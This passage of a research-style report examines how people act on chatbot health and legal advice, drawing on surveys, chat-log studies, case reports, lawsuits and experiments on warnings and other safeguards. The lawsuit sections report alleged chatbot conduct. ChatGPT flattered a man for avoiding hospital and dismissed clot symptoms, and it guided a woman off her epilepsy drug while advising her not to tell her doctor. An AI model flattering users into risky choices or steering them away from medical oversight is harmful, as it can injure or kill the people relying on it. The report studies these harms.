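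Attempts to teach AI literacy have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025) reports that a brief intervention did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Both results may be right, because managing how one uses a chatbot and rejecting a particular wrong recommendation are separate skills.

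A person with AI literacy, like a programmer who understands sampling, has a reason to check an answer but may not know what to look for. Roemer and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot at least one challenging question when in doubt, but they have not yet tested this advice systematically. Their two successful students already had some idea of what to ask.

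## Surveys and records of how people use the advice

In an experiment, researchers decide which wrong answers people see and watch what people do with them. It is harder to find out how often people act on unchecked answers in ordinary life. The evidence comes from polls, online forum posts and records of real conversations. Most polls have asked only about related behaviour, such as whether people saw a doctor afterwards.

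### Seeing a doctor afterwards

KFF (2026), an American non-profit that studies health policy, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 29 per cent had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16 per cent about their mental health, with 32 per cent asking about one or both. Of those who asked about physical health, 58 per cent said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42 per cent of those who asked about mental health. The 58 per cent figure is based on 407 people and has a margin of error of six percentage points.

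The 42 per cent who didn't follow up may not all have acted on unchecked advice. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts has no reason to see a doctor. About two thirds of the people who asked about physical health used AI to explain a test result or diagnosis, so many of them had probably been to a doctor already. Others may have checked the answer on an official health website, which wouldn't count as following up.

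The figure also misses some people who acted without checking. A man who stops taking a tablet on a chatbot's advice and mentions it to his doctor six weeks later counts as having followed up, even though he acted first. The doctor may not hear about the chatbot. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about their health, and many had hidden this from their doctors for fear of seeming distrustful. A doctor can correct a wrong diagnosis without knowing its source, but has to know about a dose to correct it.

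Sixteen per cent of all adults, or more than half of those who asked AI about physical health, had used it to help decide whether to seek care. Those who then stayed away from the doctor may have been following its advice. KFF did not report how many of the 16 per cent went on to see a doctor.

Young adults followed up least. Among people under 30, 36 per cent had asked AI about their physical health, and nearly six in ten of those users (21 per cent of everyone under 30) had not followed up. Young people are healthier on average, so they may have needed fewer appointments. But 38 per cent of AI health users under 30 said that a major reason for asking was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

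### Visits that people skipped

Gallup, a polling company, and West Health, a group of American non-profits, surveyed 5,660 adults in late 2025. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 84 per cent of people who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days still saw a provider. Fourteen per cent said the AI's advice led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. This wording usefully excludes people who never needed an appointment, but it relies on people's guesses about what they would have done.

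West Health and Gallup's report, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), both convert the 14 per cent to 14 million Americans. But West Health gives the number of users as 66 million, and 14 per cent of that is about 9 million, so the percentage is safer to quote.

Skipping a visit can be the right decision. Nineteen per cent of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, though they couldn't be sure these were unnecessary. Eleven per cent said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, a figure that leaves out any unsafe advice they didn't recognise.

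More people use AI alongside a doctor's visit than instead of one. In the same survey, 59 per cent used it to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56 per cent afterwards. But the same person can use it both alongside some visits and instead of others. An Associated Press report published by PBS (2026) describes a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. Someone like her could truthfully tell a pollster that she had seen a provider that month, even if she had relied on a chatbot for every new symptom.

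### Confidence, and what is known about checking

In May 2026, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults whether they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots. Fifty-six per cent were confident that they could, as were 69 per cent of those who used AI for health information at least monthly. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, which gives little reason to trust this confidence.

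The June report on this poll found that, among people who get health information from social media, 36 per cent follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, 35 per cent consult another online source, and 21 per cent look at a health agency's website. These figures could easily be misread as covering AI users too, because the summary introduces them by suggesting that confidence may explain why few social media and AI users check what they read. The report gives no such figures for chatbot users, who may check more or less often.

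In KFF's 2024 poll, 42 per cent of adults were confident that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. In 2026, 56 per cent were confident, but that question was about health, while the 2024 question covered information of every kind, so the rise may partly reflect the change of subject. The share of adults who use chatbots for health information at least monthly, which is easier to compare, rose from 17 to 29 per cent in two years.

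Surveys produce very different results even when they ask current users about trust. KFF's March poll found that 69 per cent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 33 per cent of recent users trusted it and 4 per cent trusted it strongly. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which another 33 per cent chose. Many people apparently have no firm opinion, but lean towards trust when they have no neutral option.

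People are warier of AI when somebody else uses it on them than when they use it themselves. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 Americans. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 25 per cent said they used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms. The two groups may be largely different people, since only 21 per cent of those more worried than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60 per cent of those more excited than worried.

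### Legal advice, as told on Reddit

For legal advice, the most detailed evidence comes from people who wrote about their own cases. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI products, for posts from January 2023 to January 2026, and found 153 first-hand accounts of using AI for a real legal problem. In 77 per cent of these, the AI had drafted a document, such as a letter to a landlord or a court filing, so most of these people wanted something they could use and not just an explanation.

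An independent check, meaning a comparison with another model, a legal source or a professional, was mentioned in 17.3 per cent of the accounts. In 30 accounts, or 19.6 per cent, the writers asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while they could still change course. More than 60 per cent of the accounts mention neither. Owens and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the share of people who acted without checking, because someone who writes about getting a deposit back may not mention having looked up the law.

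Some of the checks were also weak. More than half of the accounts with an independent check described comparing models, and one writer had made them "argue with each other". Comparing models can expose an invented case, but not a mistake that the models share, and they often shared mistakes in the test on Colombian law.

The value of asking Reddit depended on the forum. Posts in the legal forums received an average of 2.5 comments, but about two thirds of these discussed the substance of the problem, and sceptical comments outnumbered supportive ones by more than six to one. Posts in the AI forums received an average of 38 comments, but only about four of these were substantive, and supportive comments outnumbered sceptical ones.

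Owens and colleagues argue that people who can't judge whether legal advice is correct judge whether it looks likely to work. A formal tone, specific details, agreement between models and emotional reassurance make the advice seem more credible. Several writers said that a lawyer-like letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the law. The waiver is good evidence that the letter worked, but not that it was legally correct, because the landlord may not have known the law either.

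The accounts only partly support this argument. They show what some people valued in the AI's text, but when a writer doesn't mention checking it, that omission doesn't show what persuaded them.

Of the 133 accounts of a dispute with an opponent, 53 described a favourable outcome and 5 an adverse one, as calculated from the published percentages. The rest had no clear result. People who win are probably more likely to post, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some posts were disguised advertising. People reported success in half of the disputes against an individual without a lawyer, but in only about a quarter of those against an individual with one. An opponent's lawyer may notice the flaws in an argument that merely sounds right, although people also tend to hire lawyers for harder cases.

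### Records of conversations

Chat records don't depend on what people remember or choose to tell, but they usually end before the person acts, so they rarely show whether the person followed the advice. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations containing 25,000 user messages, an average of just over two per conversation. They found incomplete descriptions and leading questions, much like those in the experiments.

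In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for people who came back and described what they had done. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720), a user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. In another 0.018 per cent (roughly 270), a user seemed to have done something against their own values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

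These rates are low partly because the study covered every subject, including computer code, and counted only cases with visible signs. Users who act on a wrong answer may never find out it was wrong, or may not tell the chatbot if they do. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe the rates as probable lower bounds. The study also didn't count people who followed ordinary good advice, so the rates don't measure how often users act on what they read.

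Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) measured how risky the advice was in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies for safety and placed 21 to 26 per cent of the conversations in the high-risk band, depending on the country. The rate was 8 to 12 per cent for general health information and 40 to 48 per cent for questions about managing a condition.

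The ratings also depended on who was asking. For 5,657 of the conversations, the researchers gave Gemini a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were then rated high-risk. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights, for example, may suit a healthy adult but harm someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

The figure of one in five probably overestimates how common dangerous advice is, and it does not measure injuries. No clinician checked the ratings, and the researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to count as high-risk. This scoring method may help explain why the rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, since people may talk longer with newer models. The participants were paid online workers, who are unlikely to be typical of their countries.

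*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, comes closer to measuring what people do because it links chatbot conversations to medical records. Some patients had access to a chatbot that tended to be cautious about medicines and to encourage diagnostic tests. Their doctor visits led to less prescribing and more testing. The advice seems to have affected treatment even though a doctor was involved, so seeing a doctor is a less independent check on the advice than it appears.

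### Why people ask

Three organisations have asked Americans why they use AI for health questions. Pew's report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found that 34 per cent of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Pew gives each reason as a share of all adults, so the table converts its figures to shares of users.

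| Reason | KFF, March ("major reason") | West Health-Gallup | Pew (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| Privacy or embarrassment | 36% felt more comfortable looking it up privately | 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person | 53% were uncomfortable talking about the subject |
| Cost | 19% could not afford to see a provider | 14% were unable to pay for a visit | 65% wanted free or cheap information |
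| Access | 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 16% could not reach a provider | Not among the eight purposes |

Speed is the most common reason given in every survey. The answers about cost vary more because the questions about it differ more between surveys. Very many people want free information, and a well-insured person may want it too, but far fewer are unable to pay for a doctor, and those people are mostly poorer. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 32 per cent of users with household incomes below $24,000 said they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2 per cent of those earning $180,000 or more.

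### People who have nobody else to ask

Many people defend chatbot advice by arguing that imperfect advice is better than none. Some users can't afford or reach a doctor, and 42 per cent of users in the West Health-Gallup survey wanted help outside normal hours. The need may be even greater in law. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate that Americans on low incomes get no help or too little with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. A chatbot can also direct people to a professional they would have avoided. One person interviewed by Ding and Wang had hoped a problem would go away, until the AI advised going to a major hospital without delay.

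But the same people are the least able to get a second opinion. The student with the headache can call a nurse, but for someone without insurance a check may cost a week's wages, so more of the chatbot's mistakes will go uncorrected. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a missing referral does the most damage where clinicians are hard to reach. Of 128 high-risk conversations they read closely, 56 lacked a referral that the user needed or played down the urgency. They also mention that ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

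Both sides can be right, because a chatbot may lead to fewer bad decisions among people without a doctor while each remaining mistake does more harm because nobody catches it. Whether these people gain overall depends on where they would otherwise get advice. For many, that is a search engine or a free health website, which the Oxford trial found no worse than a chatbot for choosing a level of care.

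The argument also applies to only some of the use. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48 per cent of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28 per cent of lower-income adults, although KFF's June report found less variation by income. A well-insured person who asks a chatbot because it is quick can still call a doctor. Lower-income adults are also less hopeful about AI in medicine. In the Pew survey, a quarter expected it to improve patients' health, compared with 55 per cent of upper-income adults.

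For people who have nobody else to ask, offering cheap ways to check the advice is better than withholding it. "See a doctor" is little use to someone who can't afford one. A chatbot would help more by naming a free nurse line or community clinic, and by explaining which symptoms mean they should go to hospital whatever it costs.

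## Case reports and lawsuits

Case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, and lawsuits can record what happened to someone who acted on a chatbot's advice, from the question to the injury. Polls and chat records seldom do. Case reports and lawsuits cover very few people, and lawyers write complaints to win, but these sources show what real users knew and how they came to act without a proper check or despite one.

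### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness, and he first told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. The cause was sodium bromide, which he had bought online and used in place of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months.

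Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can produce psychosis. It was once common, because many sedatives contained bromide. The man's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

He had studied nutrition at college. After reading about the harms of salt, he could find only advice about eating less sodium, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can take the place of chloride. He knew enough about nutrition to think of the experiment, which someone with no such knowledge probably never would have, but he didn't know that bromide is toxic.

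The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the AI. Based on the dates, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They suspect the answer the man read was about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, it may have been true, and he applied it to his diet himself.

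Nobody knows how many questions he asked, or whether he mentioned that he meant to eat the substance. A pharmacist or a web search for "sodium bromide poisoning" could have stopped him in minutes. He had also noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep, thirst and slight unsteadiness, which were warning signs but are easy to blame on other things. Once the poisoning was severe, it also made him paranoid, which damaged the judgement he needed to work out what was wrong.

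When asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Under those terms, the service is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and users should not rely on it as their only source.

Current chatbots seem to handle the question better. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four of them, and none repeated the error (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, 2026). He thought the remaining problem was what the answers left out. This was one writer's informal test, and he can't have used the man's exact words, because nobody has them.

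### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a pastor in his mid-fifties, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lung's arteries) that nearly killed him a year earlier. The account below gives his allegations, as stated in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

Winters had no medical training, but he had spent years reading about his symptoms after several doctors largely dismissed them. He began using GPT-4o in June 2024, at first for general questions. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, it listed possible causes, explained when to seek help and told him to consult a healthcare provider. Over the following months his questions became more personal, and it reminded him less often to consult a provider. By March 2025 ChatGPT was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

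That June he had a dizzy spell at home and a worse one while preaching. An emergency crew examined him after the second and told him he seemed stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It confirmed part of the diagnosis when he asked it to. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor, and it explained how to get back to his chair.

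He had better sources of advice nearby. His wife is a registered nurse, and he told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital. ChatGPT replied that he was doing something "incredibly brave" that most people didn't understand. It also used the language of his faith, telling him he would stand again because he had been "faithful in the recliner".

Hours before the embolism, Winters told ChatGPT that his groin was tender. ChatGPT called it "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems. To a doctor, new groin pain in a man who has barely moved for a month suggests a clot. Winters had mentioned both the pain and the immobility but didn't know that the combination mattered, and ChatGPT attributed the pain to the problems he had been describing for months.

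OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Winters's lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote, and the full record may contain more advice to see a doctor than the messages they quoted.

### Wan v. OpenAI

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle, had taken lamotrigine for several years to prevent epileptic seizures. She worried that it was affecting her speech, and when Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she wanted to speak more fluently in interviews. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports their allegation that on 16 January GPT-4o started her on a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. She died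 on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

Wan had a doctor's appointment on 29 January, about halfway through the plan. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the reduction. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug in her body, and the chatbot praised her for it. The doctor didn't know about the reduction, so the appointment couldn't work as a check on the plan.

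Looking up the plan might not have saved her either. The drug's official US label warns against stopping abruptly and calls for reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks. A 25-day plan is slower than that, so the label could easily have reassured her. But the schedule is for patients who are coming off the drug, and doesn't establish that a particular patient can safely do without it. The tenant would have had the same trouble if she had looked up her 21-day limit. Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.

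Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) adds that the newspaper found at least 158 questions in the chat logs about her concerns with the reduction. She was taking her doubts to the source of the plan, ChatGPT, which occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them but mostly did not. She allegedly had seizures as the dose fell, and ChatGPT described her symptoms as part of recovery.

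An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after the likely date of her death.

Both suits, in the San Francisco County Superior Court, accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), a Newsweek article of 1 December, says the suits were filed and reports no ruling in either.

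A third family sued in May 2026 over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. They allege that ChatGPT recommended mixing the sedative Xanax with the herbal drug kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). According to the complaint, as reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), his mother once asked him whether the chatbot was always reliable, and he answered that it had access to everything on the internet, so it "had to be right". If that is accurate, he lacked AI literacy as well as medical knowledge, and he made a similar mistake to the many Americans who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

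### Nine tax cases that never existed

Felicity Harber sold a property in Britain and failed to tell the tax authority, HMRC, that she owed capital gains tax. HMRC fined her about £3,265. She appealed without a lawyer, arguing that her mental health and her ignorance of the law gave her a reasonable excuse. She gave the tribunal the names and summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won with similar arguments.

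In *Harber v HMRC*, decided in December 2023, the tribunal found that nine cases Harber had cited did not exist, and concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had generated them. Harber said they came from a friend in a solicitor's office, so she may never have seen the chatbot's answer, and nobody knows what the friend typed.

The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known the cases were false or how to check them. She asked how it could be sure that HMRC's own cases were real. The tribunal replied that HMRC had supplied the full judgments, which anyone could also read on free public websites. Checking there would have taken her a few minutes and required no legal training, but she didn't know the websites existed.

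She lost the appeal because the tribunal applied settled law to her circumstances and found no reasonable excuse, not because of the invented cases. Courts elsewhere have been harsher. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man representing himself in Missouri filed a brief in which 22 of the 24 cited cases were fictitious. He blamed an online consultant he had hired. The appeal court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal costs.

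### A diagnosis that 17 doctors had missed

In September 2023 the American programme *Today* reported on a boy called Alex, who had been in pain since he was four. Over three years he saw 17 doctors, and none found a cause that explained all his symptoms. His mother, Courtney, copied the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line and added that he wouldn't sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue stops the spinal cord from moving freely as the child grows.

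Courtney found a group for families of children with the condition, and their stories sounded like her son Alex's. She asked a new neurosurgeon whether he might have it, and the neurosurgeon saw on Alex's existing scans where the cord was tethered. Alex then had an operation.

Courtney knew no more about the spine than Winters knew about blood clots, but part of what she typed came from a specialist's reading of a scan, which gave the chatbot facts a parent could not have observed. She also knew her son well enough to add a detail that could easily have seemed too trivial to mention. Most importantly, she used the answer to choose which doctor to see, and nobody operated until a surgeon had looked at the images. If ChatGPT had been wrong, the family would have lost the price of an appointment, so under the checking rule the answer was worth acting on even at a fairly high error rate.

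### From the answer to the injury

To blame a chatbot for an injury, one has to show that its answer changed what the person did, and that what the person did caused the harm. In the bromide case, the evidence that taking bromide caused the harm is strong. The man's blood level leaves no doubt about the poison, and he got better once he stopped taking it. The evidence that the chatbot changed what he did is much weaker. He was already distilling his own water and following an extremely restrictive diet. The chat is missing, so he may have gone looking for bromide because of an answer about cleaning products, or he might have found it on a website anyway.

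In Wan's case, journalists have read the logs, which document the chatbot's part in the plan. It is harder to establish how far the reduction contributed to her death. The level of lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range, and stopping the drug can bring on seizures, but people with epilepsy can also die suddenly while still on their medicine.

In the Winters case, both points are open to dispute. His doctors concluded that the clots formed because he hardly moved, but they also thought that smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms at home. If clots were already behind the first dizzy spells, the time in the recliner can't have started the illness, and the chatbot may mainly have delayed the diagnosis, which would be a different accusation but still a serious one. He had also distrusted doctors before he started using ChatGPT,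 and the emergency crew had found nothing alarming.

Doctors have the same difficulty with reports of people who become psychotic while using chatbots. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who describe one such patient, say it is unclear how many of these cases are new illnesses and how many are existing ones getting worse. A single case has no comparison group to help answer such questions. Nobody can know what would have happened if Wan had asked a search engine instead in January 2026, or whether an eighteenth doctor would have diagnosed Alex.

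A well-documented case can still refute a claim that something doesn't happen. OpenAI tells people in its terms not to rely on the chatbot alone, but the bromide case gives reason to doubt that this is enough. Cases can also reveal a route to harm that nobody has tested. In most experiments on overreliance, people get one or a few answers and then make a decision. Wan and Winters allegedly talked for months with a program that remembered or reused what they had told it, and asked the same program about their doubts. An experiment could measure whether long conversations make people less willing to check what they are told, though the suits are only a reason to run it.

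### Which stories become public

Public cases can't show how common such harm is, because their number depends on both how many people are harmed and what share of those cases become public, and neither is known. Suppose that ten serious injuries a year become public among the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. That would fit a rate of one injury per million users, which means 300 injuries, with one in 30 becoming public. It would also fit a rate of one per 10,000 users, which means 30,000 injuries, with one in 3,000 becoming public.

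Severe harms are more likely to reach the courts and the press. A lawsuit needs an injury large enough to justify the cost, and editors prefer stories about deaths to stories about minor harms. Novelty also attracts attention. A commentator in Psychiatric Times (2025) thought the bromide patient's hallucinations were arguably more interesting to psychiatrists than the AI that "stole the stage". If the patient had got the idea from a library book, his doctors might still have published the case, since bromism is now rare, but few newspapers would have covered it.

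Other harms stay hidden. People can report bad advice only if they realise it was wrong, and a tenant who misses a deadline because of it may just conclude that courts are strict. Families need the chat logs to build a case, and some patients never tell their doctors that they asked a chatbot. Invented court cases are easier to discover because opponents and judges have a reason to look them up, so they probably make up a larger share of the public record than of the harm.

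Successes are reported selectively too. Alex's story was worth broadcasting because a chatbot succeeded where 17 doctors had failed. A television programme would not have featured a parent who took a chatbot's suggestion to a surgeon and learned that it was wrong, so Alex's story doesn't show how many such suggestions are right. The most useful successes may be too ordinary to report, such as when a chatbot tells someone with a sudden headache to go to hospital and he is treated in time.

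## Experiments on warnings, sources and other safeguards

A developer can make a chatbot warn its users, decline some questions, show where its answers come from, or ask about the user's situation before answering. Researchers have tested all four safeguards, but they have mostly measured how much people trust the chatbot or how often they accept its answers. These measures don't show whether people make better decisions, because someone who stops trusting a chatbot follows less of its good advice as well as its bad advice.

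### Warnings

Many chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the standard line. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example of a flawed health conversation and explained what was wrong with it. Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and two read about risks specific to health. One group in each pair also read how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and answered questions about trust.

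Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The cards didn't raise people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot, which averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a gap that may be due to chance.

Lower trust may have been an improvement for some participants. Among those who saw only the standard line, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. But Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone rejected a wrong answer or accepted a right one. People who had just read several cards about AI failures may also have guessed how the researchers expected them to respond.

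Many participants wrote that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One admitted that some responses had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Users at home don't have the card that pointed out these errors to participants.

Warnings about where a system tends to fail look more useful than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In one experiment, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, people were better at catching errors after reading a description of the kinds of case the system got wrong. To write such a warning for a chatbot, a developer would have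 to know where it tends to fail, for example that it often gets court deadlines wrong.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer can backfire. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often when uncertainty was shown word by word, but they were no better at detecting errors. Another format led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the markings instead.

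### An adviser that sometimes declines

Kalai and colleagues want models to answer "I don't know" more often instead of guessing. This would help little if people then ignored the advice the models still gave. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response and could then change their choice.

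The AI advised one group on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed only "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest switched to the recommended option in 38.2 per cent of choices when the AI had always advised, and in 53.3 per cent when it had sometimes declined. Among the other 340, the rate fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent, which may be due to chance. The first group seems to have grown tired of weighing up constant advice. They rated the effort of dealing with it about a fifth lower when the AI sometimes declined.

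Accepting more advice doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. When a participant's first choice was already good, the AI recommended the other good option, so switching didn't improve the choice. An exploratory analysis found that the self-rated experts made more good final choices when the AI had sometimes declined. But the AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether declining helps people resist bad advice.

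The AI in the experiment also declined at random, whereas a real system would try to decline the questions it was likely to get wrong. Suppose a chatbot would get 5 out of 100 questions wrong, but it declines 10, including 3 of those 5. Of the 90 answers it gives, 2 are wrong. Someone who accepts 70 per cent of its answers, right or wrong, would follow 1.4 wrong answers on average instead of 3.5. But the chatbot has also withheld 7 correct answers, and the user has to take all 10 questions somewhere else.

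### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI answer. They gave 162 Americans three news articles about threatened animals and AI-written answers to five questions about each article, such as where the study took place. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. To judge the answers, a third of the participants could consult the full article, a third saw three relevant passages from it, and a third read an AI-written explanation.

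| Help available | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If people accept a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, their acceptance rate is 0.7r + 0.3w and their accuracy is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w). Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

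$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy}}{0.6}$$

The three groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, because people who read the AI explanations accepted nearly all the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. If only 5 per cent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group that read explanations would have been the most accurate, at about 95 per cent, while still accepting most of the errors.

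The design made the explanations especially persuasive. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, whether it was right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion. A user who asks a chatbot why it gave some advice may similarly get a well-written argument for that advice.

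The passages came with no judgement of whether the answer was correct, so people had to compare the two themselves. This worked because the article contained the correct information, whereas the pages that CORA cited to skin specialists sometimes didn't settle the question. Short passages may also leave out something important. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people were most accurate with the full article, although the difference in accuracy between the article and the passages may be due to chance.

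### Questions before the answer

Google has tested chatbots that ask about the user's situation before answering. The studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* began with interviews of 33 people, in three rounds. In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked several questions before answering. In the second, the questions appeared in or after long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

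The researchers then put the questions in one column and the best answer so far in another. In a fourth study, 130 people tried this version and an ordinary chatbot with their own health questions. They rated the new version as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. Google staff both built and tested the product, the samples were small, and the studies measured satisfaction. They show that people will accept questions from a chatbot if they notice them, but don't show that people make better decisions afterwards.

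*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions to gather more information. Some participants also reported a clinician's diagnosis. The chatbot's list of five possible causes was more likely to include that diagnosis when it had asked follow-up questions, with accuracy 28 per cent higher on average. This is good evidence that the questions improve the answer, but the Oxford trial showed that people may still make the wrong decision after a chatbot has named the right condition.

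Answering a chatbot's questions may also make people less careful about what it says next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the recommendation. Two-thirds of the recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to install.

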